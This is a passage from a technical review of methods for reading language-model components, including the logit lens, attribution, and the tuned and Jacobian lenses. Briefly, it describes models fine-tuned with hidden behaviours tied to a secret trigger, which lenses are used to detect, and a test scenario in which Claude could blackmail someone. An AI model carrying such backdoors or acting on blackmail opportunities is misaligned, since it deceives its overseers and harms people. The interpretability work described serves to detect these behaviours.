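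One possible reason is that the residual stream has limited room, so a model benefits from removing information it has finished using. Direct logit attribution counts the write and its removal as separate contributions, so looking at the early head alone would exaggerate its effect. Janiak and colleagues attributed the difference between the logits of the top two tokens on 30 samples of text. The early head's contribution and the erasing heads' response to it had a correlation of −0.70, and the response cancelled 61% of the contribution on average.

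Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which the attribution is plainly misleading. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the early head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". When they fed the head 300 unrelated pieces of text in place of the prompt, its apparent contribution did not change, while the contributions of other high-scoring heads changed strongly. The early head adds much the same output whatever its input, and part of that output lines up with the token "bottom", so it was not using the prompt to choose "bottom". Since this is one head in one small model, the result doesn't show how common erasure is. An easy way to check other components is to give them unrelated input and to try prompts with different correct answers.

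Large opposing contributions are common. Oskin added up every contribution that lowered the predicted token's logit and compared the sum with the net total of all contributions. The opposing sum was a median of seven times the net total across eighteen models, and twenty times in the 12-layer model.

This makes it surprisingly hard to say how many components a prediction depends on. A common approach is to rank the components by contribution and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total, but there are three possible totals. Writing $\kappa_u$ for the contribution of component $u$, they are

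$$\text{net} = \sum_u \kappa_u, \qquad \text{positive} = \sum_u \max(\kappa_u, 0), \qquad \text{absolute} = \sum_u |\kappa_u|$$

Suppose four components contribute +4, +3, +2 and +1, another 500 contribute +0.06 each, and 500 more contribute −0.06 each. The small contributions cancel, so the net is 10, and the three largest components supply 90% of it. Reaching 90% of the positive total, which is 40, or of the absolute total, which is 70, also takes hundreds of the small components.

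| Total used | Components needed, made-up example | Components needed, Oskin's 12-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 3 | 53 |
| Positive | 438 | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 888 | 23,971 |

The right-hand column gives medians over 115 predictions, in a model with 46,080 components. Oskin found similar gaps in models that other groups had trained. The count for GPT-2 was 81 with the net total and 21,390 with the absolute total, and for Mistral 7B it was 330 and 194,783. Two studies of the same model can therefore make identical measurements and still report counts that differ a hundredfold or more, if they use different totals.

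Whether to use the net contribution depends on whether the opposing contributions help the model choose its answer. Oskin tested this on pairs of positions where the preceding four tokens are the same but the model confidently predicts different tokens. If the losing token lost because components pushed it down, it should receive an unusually large share of negative contributions. In the 12-layer model, its negative contributions were 0.96 times as large as its positive ones, compared with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. The losing token lost because other components raised the winner more. Suppression neurons of the kind that Gurnee and colleagues describe may still affect particular tokens, but they do not make the losing token's overall ratio unusual.

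Much of the cancelling also has little to do with the input. In the 12-layer model, the components' average activations account for about three quarters of the positive and negative contributions. They account for almost all of the contributions in two models that Oskin trained with bounded activation functions, about half in GPT-2, and a quarter in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B.

The net count can also mislead, because a few large constants can dominate the sum. In one of the models that Oskin trained, four attention channels wrote large constants at every position, and the net count was one or two components with the constants included and 94 without them. A count of 53 means only that the 53 largest contributions add up to 90% of the net. The other components may still have an effect, and only experiments that remove or keep components can show which ones the prediction needs.

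### Some neurons act through the normalisation

Gurnee and colleagues' neuron with large weights and almost uniform token scores affected the prediction by rescaling the final vector. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how such neurons, called entropy neurons, do this. They used singular value decomposition to rank the 768 perpendicular directions of GPT-2 small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to each. The response is close to zero from about the 755th direction on, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along these last few directions. Their output makes the final vector longer without directly changing the logits, and the normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number.

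The four-token model can show the effect if it has a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores, and if it divides its final vector by the vector's length. A final vector of (3, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0), which gives "dog" a logit of 2 and a probability of 56%. If a neuron then adds (0, 0, 4), the length increases from 3 to 5 and the normalised vector becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8). Every logit shrinks to 60% of what it was, and the probability of "dog" falls to 45%. The tokens stay in the same order, but their probabilities are closer together. The logit lens gives this neuron a score of 0 for every token. Direct logit attribution also gives it 0, because it treats the length as a constant.

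To measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average and recorded the change in the model's loss. They did this once with the normalisation free to respond, which gives the total effect, and once with the divisor frozen at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share that depends on the normalisation is then

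$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly over 25,600 tokens of web text. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The logit lens therefore misses something important about a few neurons. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in the last layers of Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, so the problem is not limited to old or small models.

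These neurons appear to protect the model against overconfidence. When a passage repeats itself, a model can assign a very high probability to the repetition continuing, and entropy neurons lower that probability. This increases the loss when the prediction is right and reduces it when the prediction is wrong.

When a neuron has a long write vector but nearly uniform token scores, the scores may not show what the neuron does. Weight decay would probably have shrunk the vector if the neuron did nothing useful.

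### Content that no token expresses

A vector can also have a strong, specific effect while its token list makes no sense. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows this with function vectors. A function vector is the average residual stream at the last token of prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, minus the same average for prompts without examples. Adding it to the residual stream on a new prompt can make the model do the task without any examples. A function vector is not a write vector, because it combines the outputs of many components. But researchers can read it in the same way, and they already know its effect, so it is a useful test of the reading.

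Nadaf tested 12 tasks, with eight prompt templates each, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Some vectors for past tenses, plurals and English–Spanish translation produced the right answer more than 90% of the time. Yet the 50 highest-scoring tokens of such vectors included fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 were correct answers to any item in the task, depending on the model. The vector for naming a word's first letter was a partial exception. About 82% of that vector's top tokens in the base Llama model were single characters, though not the right ones.

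Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions, such as "give the past tense", rather than answers. That is plausible, since one vector has to work for every verb and could hardly contain each verb's past tense. But frame mismatch may also contribute to the incoherent lists, because the vectors work best in early layers. Nadaf tried to rule this out with a simplified tuned lens that learns to rescale and shift each coordinate separately. That correction cannot undo a rotation, such as the one in the four-token example, so frame mismatch could still partly explain the lists.

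The study's title comes from another comparison. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf checked whether adding the vector gave the right answer for more than 10% of items, and whether the logit lens, applied at any layer without the vector, ranked the right token in its top ten for more than 10% of items.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
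| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

In 10 of the 72 cases (14%), the vector steered the model although the lens did not find the answer. The most striking case was the capitals task on the base Llama model, where steering reached 88.0% and the lens 5.6%. A small neural network trained on the same states recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the logit lens than it seems. The 5.6% comes from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens should give the model's own next-token prediction. So without the vector, the model itself rarely ranked the right token in its top ten, and the lens did not miss an answer the model was about to give. The two success rates also use different criteria, since steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in a few generated tokens, while the lens has to rank one particular token in its top ten. In the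 first-letter task, which accounts for three of the ten cases, any generated word that contains the letter could count as a success. The incoherent token lists do not depend on this comparison and are more relevant to anyone reading write vectors.

Ordinary components can also matter mainly for what they supply to other components. About a quarter of the components in Oskin's 12-layer model are never among the strongest contributors to any prediction. But when Oskin ranked components by how much they contribute to the inputs of those strongest contributors, a third of the highest-ranked ones came from that quarter. A component with an unreadable token list may therefore still matter, so it makes sense to check how later components use what it writes.

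### Misreading a list

Even when the multiplication is appropriate, people can misread the result, because some tokens score highly for almost any vector. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a token with a long unembedding row tends to get extreme scores, high or low. Oskin estimated that this alone would put the token a model predicts among a component's top 100 between 0.5% and 13% of the time, depending on the model. For GPT-2, 100 tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary would include the predicted token about 0.2% of the time.

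Readings of whole states have a similar bias. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities for each token over a large sample of text and compared them with the averages of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two, which would be zero if they were identical, was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. So a token that ranks first at a middle layer may rank first there on almost any text. Comparing a component's top tokens with those of random vectors and other components at the same layer shows which tokens are specific to that component.

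Sometimes, though, a neuron's function is to change the scores of common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Such a neuron moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which a model tends to default to when its uncertainty is high. Its top tokens might be function words and commas, or assorted very rare strings. Neither list would reveal the pattern, but plotting the neuron's scores for all tokens against their frequency would.

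Looking only at the top of a list also misses much of what a component does. Oskin identified the tokens each component had helped to predict and checked where they ranked in the list from its write vector. These tokens were typically at the 86th percentile, and only a third were in the top 1%, which is about 500 tokens in a vocabulary of GPT-2's size. Most of the tokens a component helps to predict would therefore not appear among the 30 that Geva and colleagues showed their annotators.

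Word fragments can make a reader miss a real pattern or see a false one. A list of fragments may look like noise when each one completes a word that the previous token began, as "oregressive" completes "autoregressive". A reader may also take "oman" for the country when the neuron is completing "woman". Reading the text before the positions where the neuron is most active usually shows which word the fragment belongs to.

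Ignoring the sign of the activation causes larger errors, at least in models with gated neurons. Oskin found that 48% of the components that carry a prediction in Llama-3.2-1B have negative activations, as do 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and none in GPT-2. Oskin then amplified individual components and checked whether the tokens on a component's list rose more than those on other components' lists. With the sign ignored, the lists passed this test 52% of the time in Llama and 57% in Qwen. For components with negative activations, the rates were 4% and 11%. Accounting for the sign raised the overall rates to 96% and 97%. The write vectors were the same in both tests, so nearly all the failures came from reading the wrong end of the list.

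Finally, people see patterns in lists that have none, as the annotators' labels for random vectors showed. Automatic scores need the same kind of control. Oskin measured how strongly a unit's response concentrates on a single token, and one badly degenerate model scored 16.9 times the random baseline, even though its 1,536 units shared only nine distinct names. A list shared by many components is better evidence about the model than about any one of them.

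| Cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers use another frame | Whole states at that depth decode to nonsense or to the input token | Compare components in the receiving layer's frame |
| Later components erase the write | The component's contribution stays the same on unrelated text | Replace its input, and vary the correct answer |
| Contributions cancel | The number of components changes enormously with the choice of total | State the total, and give the net and absolute counts |
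| The effect goes through the normalisation | A long write vector has nearly uniform scores | Compare the effects with the divisor free and frozen |
| No token expresses the content | A strong effect comes with an incoherent list | Change the component and observe the model's behaviour |
| Some tokens score highly for any vector | The same tokens top many lists | Compare with random vectors and other components |
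| The activation is negative | Amplifying the component lowers the listed tokens | Multiply the scores by the signed activation |
| The pattern is due to chance | Readers find themes in random lists too | Mix random lists in with the real ones |

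## Correcting the reading for depth

In the rotated four-token model, the logit lens ranks "dog" first for a neuron that promotes "run". Rotating the write vector by 90 degrees before multiplying it by the unembedding corrects the error. The later layers of a real model do something more complicated than a rotation, but a matrix may still approximate their effect on a vector. Researchers have estimated such matrices either by training them to reproduce the model's predictions or by differentiating the model.

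### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It gives each layer its own affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Fitting the map for layer $\ell$ takes four steps.

1. Freeze the model and run it on ordinary text. At every position, record the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and the model's final probabilities $p$.
2. Compute $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, then apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. Call the resulting probabilities $q$.
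3. Measure how far $q$ is from $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

4. Adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ by gradient descent to reduce the average divergence. The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, so training starts from the logit lens.

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and large when $q$ gives little probability to a token that is likely under $p$. In the rotated model, with the neuron's activation at 2, the state before the rotation is (2, 0) and the final vector is (0, 2). The logit lens gives "run" a probability of about 1%, while the model gives it 93%, and the divergence is about 5.5 bits. If $A_\ell$ is the 90-degree rotation and $b_\ell$ is zero, the divergence is zero on every input.

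The matrix corrects for the change of frame, and the constant approximates what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues trained the map on the model's final probabilities rather than the actual next token, so that it would not learn information about the text that the model had not learned. They also kept the model's unembedding instead of learning a new one for each layer. For GPT-2 small, each map's matrix has about 590,000 numbers, while a new unembedding would have about 38.6 million per layer. When they tried learning a new unembedding, it needed much more training and often predicted worse.

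In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was much less biased towards particular tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also gave plausible predictions at much earlier layers. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, its divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens fitted to Vicuna itself, and on conversations there was no significant difference.

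Belrose and colleagues also searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output and removed them from the model's states. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output. The tuned lens therefore relies on directions that matter to the model, but this doesn't show that each direction promotes the tokens the lens assigns to it.

### A lens for each attention head

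Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (*Attention Lens*, 2023) trained a separate map for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Each map converts one head's output directly into a score for every vocabulary token, which takes about 38 million parameters. Belrose and colleagues had avoided maps of this size. Together, the 144 maps have about 5.5 billion parameters, far more than GPT-2 small itself.

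For example, when a prompt asked the model to correct the grammar of "The apple are red", the top 50 tokens for head 8 in layer 9 were mostly punctuation and function words. When the prompt also told the model to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the top 50 included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich", so the head's output evidently depends on the topic.

It is less clear whether the head promotes those tokens. Each map learns to reproduce the model's whole prediction from one head's output. A token can therefore rank highly because the model tends to predict it when the head produces that output, even if only other components promote it. Sakarvadia and colleagues also had doubts about this objective, and suggested training the maps to relate a head's output to the model's input instead. They judged the lists by inspection and left causal tests to later work. A follow-up, *Towards Interpreting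 Language Models* (2024), still covered only GPT-2 small.

### Carrying one write through the map

A tuned lens for whole states avoids part of this problem, because one can split its reading among components in the same way as a final logit. The corrected contribution of component $u$ to the logit of token $t$ is

$$\kappa^{A}_{u,t} = \frac{a_u}{\rho_A}\,(A_\ell c_u)\cdot\big(\gamma \odot (U_t - \bar U)\big)$$

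where $\rho_A$ is the scale of the mapped state. The only change from direct logit attribution is that $A_\ell c_u$ replaces $c_u$, so one can still rank the vocabulary once for each write vector. The constant $b_\ell$ also contributes to every logit, but it belongs to no component.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use a score of this kind to find the attention heads that retrieve facts from long prompts. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki", the name that answers the question. Its contribution from source position $j$ to the answer $y$ is

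$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; U_y \cdot (W_O v_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value vector and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The head's score is its total over the positions that contain the relevant fact, minus its total over all other positions, rescaled to the same length. Gema and colleagues prove that a linear correction leaves the attention weight alone and changes only the other factor. With a tuned lens, that factor becomes $U_y \cdot (A_\ell W_O v_j)$.

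The uncorrected score works well on most of the six models tested. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to zero. Choosing the heads with the best earlier method, which uses only where heads attend, reduced it to 0.292. Google's Gemma-3-27B was an exception. Disabling 20 heads reduced the overlap to 0.369 when the heads were chosen by what they write, and to 0.118 when they were chosen by attention weight alone.

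If a frame mismatch had caused this reversal, the tuned lens should have corrected it. When Gema and colleagues disabled many heads, the corrected score closed much of the gap. But the heads it ranked highest had less effect on the model than the heads the uncorrected score ranked highest. A frame mismatch therefore explains the reversal only partly, if at all.

A fixed matrix cannot represent a write whose effect depends on what else is in the residual stream. Suppose one head writes $x$, another writes $y$, each is 0 or 1, and a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$. Then $x$ affects the neuron only when $y$ is 1, but any fixed matrix gives $x$ the same contribution whatever $y$ is. The same problem arises when a write changes where a later head attends.

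To include such effects, Gema and colleagues ran the model with and without the relevant fact, then copied one head's activation at a time from the first run into the second. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Interactions may explain the small overlap, but testing one head at a time can also miss heads whose function other heads duplicate.

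### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a lens that they obtain by differentiating the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of partial derivatives that it averages. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives a convenient definition. Take a passage, a position $t$ in it, and a position $t'$ that is either $t$ or later. Replace the state at $t$ after layer $\ell$ with an arbitrary vector $x$ and let the later layers compute as usual. The final state at $t'$ is then a function $F(x)$. For a small change $\delta$,

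$$F(h_{\ell,t} + \delta) \approx F(h_{\ell,t}) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\delta$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Jacobian $\partial F/\partial x$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final state changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. This matrix differs from passage to passage, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

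$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a state, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this procedure is the logit lens.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, show how the Jacobian separates direct effects from indirect ones. Every block adds its output to its input, so the derivative across a block is the identity $I$ plus the derivative of the block's output. By the chain rule, the derivative across all the later layers is

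$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (I + J^k_{\text{FFN}})(I + J^k_{\text{Attn}})$$

with the last layer on the left. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route that a change can take to the output. The logit lens keeps only the identity term, the route that bypasses every later block.

In the rotated model, the later layers add $(-x-y,\; x-y)$ when the stream holds $(x, y)$. The derivative of that addition is the same for every input, so averaging changes nothing:

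$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the 90-degree rotation, so the lens scores each token correctly. Each score is the sum of a direct effect and an effect through the later layers.

| Token | Direct effect | Effect through the later layers | Jacobian lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | −1 | 1 |
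| cat | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| run | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| the | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The Jacobian lens correctly puts "run" first. In a real model the derivative varies, and averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the size of a direction's effect and its consistency across contexts and across distances between positions to predict what the lens will recover. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that most of the Jacobian's magnitude comes from pairs of nearby positions and from a few special positions, and that the remaining pairs add mostly noise. It proposes averaging only the pairs with the largest Jacobians.

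### Finding what a model works out silently

To complete a sentence about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model has to identify the planet as Mars before it can answer "red", although "Mars" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, where each prompt requires a known, single-token intermediate like this. They compared how well three lenses found the intermediate in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

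Each lens's score combines how often the intermediate appeared among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, for a range of values of $k$. A lens that always ranked the intermediate first would score 1.

| Prompt set | What the model has to work out | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop facts | The linking fact, such as "Mars" | Modest |
| Association | A concept that a passage evokes without naming it | Modest |
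| Multilingual | A concept, in English, behind a prompt in another language | Substantial |
| Order of operations | The result of an earlier step in a calculation | Substantial |
| Poetry | A word for a coming rhyme | Substantial |
| Typo | The correct spelling of a misspelled word | Substantial |

The tuned lens did worse than both the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. It found almost nothing on the association and poetry sets, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. On the planet question, the Jacobian lens's top token changed from "color" to "Mars" and then to "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the network's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards.

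Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens associates with the intermediates. On the multi-hop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. This advantage is partly by construction, because the Jacobian lens derives its directions from their effect on the output.

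A more convincing test swaps the amounts of two intermediates in the state, for example putting one country in place of another, and checks whether the model's answer changes to fit the new intermediate. The answer is a different token from the one the direction names, so directly promoting the named token would not be enough. In Claude models of three sizes, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than those along the other lenses' directions.

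In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda considers another explanation and thinks it unlikely. The directions for "France" and "Paris" might overlap, so that swapping countries also swaps their capitals. If so, swapping the answers directly should work about as well as swapping the intermediates, but swapping the intermediates worked significantly better in Claude's middle layers.

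The lenses ranked very differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens came closest to the final prediction at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

The tuned lens's success in early layers also depends little on the input. In roughly the first third of the network, its directions for tokens were almost the same as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed its constant $b_\ell$, the two lenses' readings became nearly identical, so the gain came from adding the same vector to every state. That constant belongs to no component, so correcting a write vector with the tuned lens in those layers of this model would give almost the same list as the logit lens.

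### Why the best predictor can miss the intermediate

These results are compatible because predicting the output and showing what a state contains are different tasks. Suppose a state contains one unit of a "Mars" direction, which the residual stream carries unchanged to the end. A later neuron also adds one unit of "red" for each unit of "Mars", but only at the one position in a hundred where the context requires a colour. The derivative of "red" with respect to "Mars" is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 0.01. The derivative of "Mars" with respect to itself is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian lens uses these averages, so it ranks "Mars" far above "red", even on a prompt where the model is about to output "red".

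Training rewards the tuned lens for predicting "red" on that prompt, so it can use anything in the state that helps, including signs that the text is asking for a colour. Nanda similarly explains that a regression finds whatever tends to accompany a concept at the final layer, including the results of later computation, whereas a derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, too small to set off new computation.

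Because a tuned lens relies on correlations, it can give misleading readings of single components. Suppose two quantities always rise and fall together in the training text, but the later layers use only one. A tuned lens can predict equally well from either, so it may assign promoted tokens to a neuron that writes the unused one. The Jacobian lens would correctly show no effect, because the derivative with respect to the unused quantity is zero.

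The Jacobian lens predicts the model's output poorly because it averages over passages. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested how well it carries information across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its top token matched the model's final top token only 2% of the time, but on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens still revealed the concept "Italy". Across that many layers, the effects of most directions vary from passage to passage and cancel in the average, leaving only the few directions whose effects are consistent. Wang and Reid conclude that agreement with the final prediction is not a suitable test of the lens, and instead judge it by whether a known concept rises in rank and whether changing that concept's direction changes the model's behaviour.

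### Reading single neurons with the Jacobian lens

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole states. To read a neuron, one can multiply its write vector by $J_\ell$ as in the example. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score so that one can compute each token's direction in advance. For a write vector and a fixed scale, the score is proportional to

$$c_u \cdot J_\ell^{\top}(\gamma \odot U_t)$$

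The method suits a single neuron better than a whole state in one respect. A derivative describes the effect of small changes, and one neuron's write is usually a small change to the residual stream, while the whole state is not.

The averaging suits neurons less well. A neuron that is active only in computer code or only after a name affects the model in those contexts, but $J_\ell$ averages over all kinds of text. By default, the Jacobian lens also averages over later positions, so it shows which tokens a write makes likelier at the current position or any later one, not just which next token it promotes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested a version restricted to the current position, which is better suited to studying next-token promotion. Nanda points out that this version beat the logit lens only slightly in their scores, so most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage comes from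 including later positions.

In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block also amplifies the lens's directions more than the write vectors of single neurons. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues fed directions of both kinds into the block and compared the size of its output with that for random directions. In the middle layers, the block amplified the Jacobian lens's directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. At every depth, it amplified the write vectors of neurons in the layer before by close to the same amount as random directions. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* repeats the comparison on Qwen3.6-27B and also finds that, in the later middle layers, neurons' write vectors are amplified much less than the lens's directions.

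A block's response to one direction in isolation only roughly predicts its response to a full state. A neuron can also matter through its direct effect, or by writing part of a direction that many neurons write together. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a typical neuron's write to have as clear an effect as a lens direction. A good reading of a whole state does not guarantee a good list for each contributing neuron.

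Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, provide some evidence on fixed directions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviours, such as bringing up a particular topic after a secret trigger. They then subtracted the original weights from the new ones, extracted the directions in which the change writes most strongly, and checked how highly each lens ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the word's rank in a list that combined all the layers, because it gave high scores to the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Lists from the Jacobian lens therefore need the same comparison with random vectors as those from the logit lens.

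The J++-lens, a refined version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, did better. It sorts states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the averages using weights chosen to recover known intermediates on labelled tasks. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and placed the word among the first ten tokens in 11. These directions summarise a change to many weights, so they are probably easier to read than an ordinary neuron's write vector.

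### Query Lens

Lee and colleagues designed Query Lens for individual directions. It interprets the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Like a neuron, each feature has a key vector, which determines its activation, and a value vector, which it adds to the sum. Query Lens multiplies the value vector by the product of derivatives across the later layers and then by the unembedding. The result is the change in each logit per unit of activation, including indirect effects through those layers.

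The method also works in the other direction. Multiplying the key vector by the derivatives across the earlier layers, back to the input embeddings, shows which replacement for the current input token would raise the feature's activation most. Researchers can therefore study detection and naming with the same method, without searching a large body of text for passages that activate the feature.

Lee and colleagues report coherent token lists for features whose logit lens lists are uninterpretable. They compute the derivatives on a reference input, while the Jacobian lens averages them over many passages. Using a relevant input can capture effects that averaging would hide, but the token list may change with the input. Both methods rely on a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate when a feature goes from inactive to strongly active.

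They also found that the same feature vector affects different parts of the network in very different ways. They propose that each layer uses only the part of the vector that lies in a small subspace specific to that layer. If so, a single token list combines several effects that one might want to examine separately.

### One token per concept

All these lenses describe a vector with tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a word that the vocabulary splits into pieces has no direction of its own. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario in which it could blackmail someone, the Jacobian lens returned the fragment "black". On a question that required thinking of photosynthesis, its best result was "phot".

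Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe a partial remedy, the template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words, and averaged the model's states just before the word. From each average they subtracted the mean for the other words, then corrected for directions in which states vary a lot anyway. This gives a direction for each whole word, and in these two cases the lens gave "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". But the method depends on which states accompany a word, so it has some of the tuned lens's weaknesses, and it covers only words on a prepared list.

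Much of a state may also have no short description in words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues approximated states with sums of about 25 of the lens's directions and found that the sums never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could explain.

### Noise in the early layers

The Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. Barez and colleagues put the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. Either the early states contain little that can be put into words, or the lens fails to detect what they contain.

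*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives evidence that the Jacobian lens is at least partly at fault. The R-lens changes how the derivative passes backwards through the network. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and splits the effect of a gated neuron evenly between its two inputs. These changes keep errors from building up over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens gave "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens gave it only at layer 14. Removing the R-lens's directions for intermediate answers such as "Japan" also reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions in nearly all the models tested, though on only 30 questions. In the smallest models, the R-lens's readings were no better than the Jacobian lens's. The R-lens's matrix is no longer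 the model's average derivative, so its scores can't be read as exact rates of change.

### Replications on other models

Nanda and two collaborators tried to replicate the main results on Qwen3.6-27B. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 25 passages and wrote new test prompts to suit the model's abilities.

| Prompt set | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
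| Typo | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, though related words ranked well on inspection |
| Multi-hop facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda counts the association result as a success because the test accepted only one correct word, and he suspects that the failures come from mistakes in the experiments or a weaker model. The multi-hop result is more awkward because it would be expected if the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, an explanation that the Claude results appeared to rule out. Nanda attributes it to questions that were too easy. He still considers the core claims replicated and prefers the Jacobian lens to the logit lens, but he expects many false positives and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

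The Jacobian lens did less well in an informal test on GPT-2. It ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at every layer of the small version and at all but one layer of the medium version. That result alone is weak evidence against the method, because the Jacobian lens was also the worst next-token predictor on Claude. It also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is stronger evidence because averaging over later positions should help with those tokens. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because the fit used up to 150 passages and ten were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses on Claude. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction has less to fix and may add more noise than it removes. The test did not cover hidden intermediates, the task on which the Jacobian lens did best on Claude.

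## Training linear probes on a component's output

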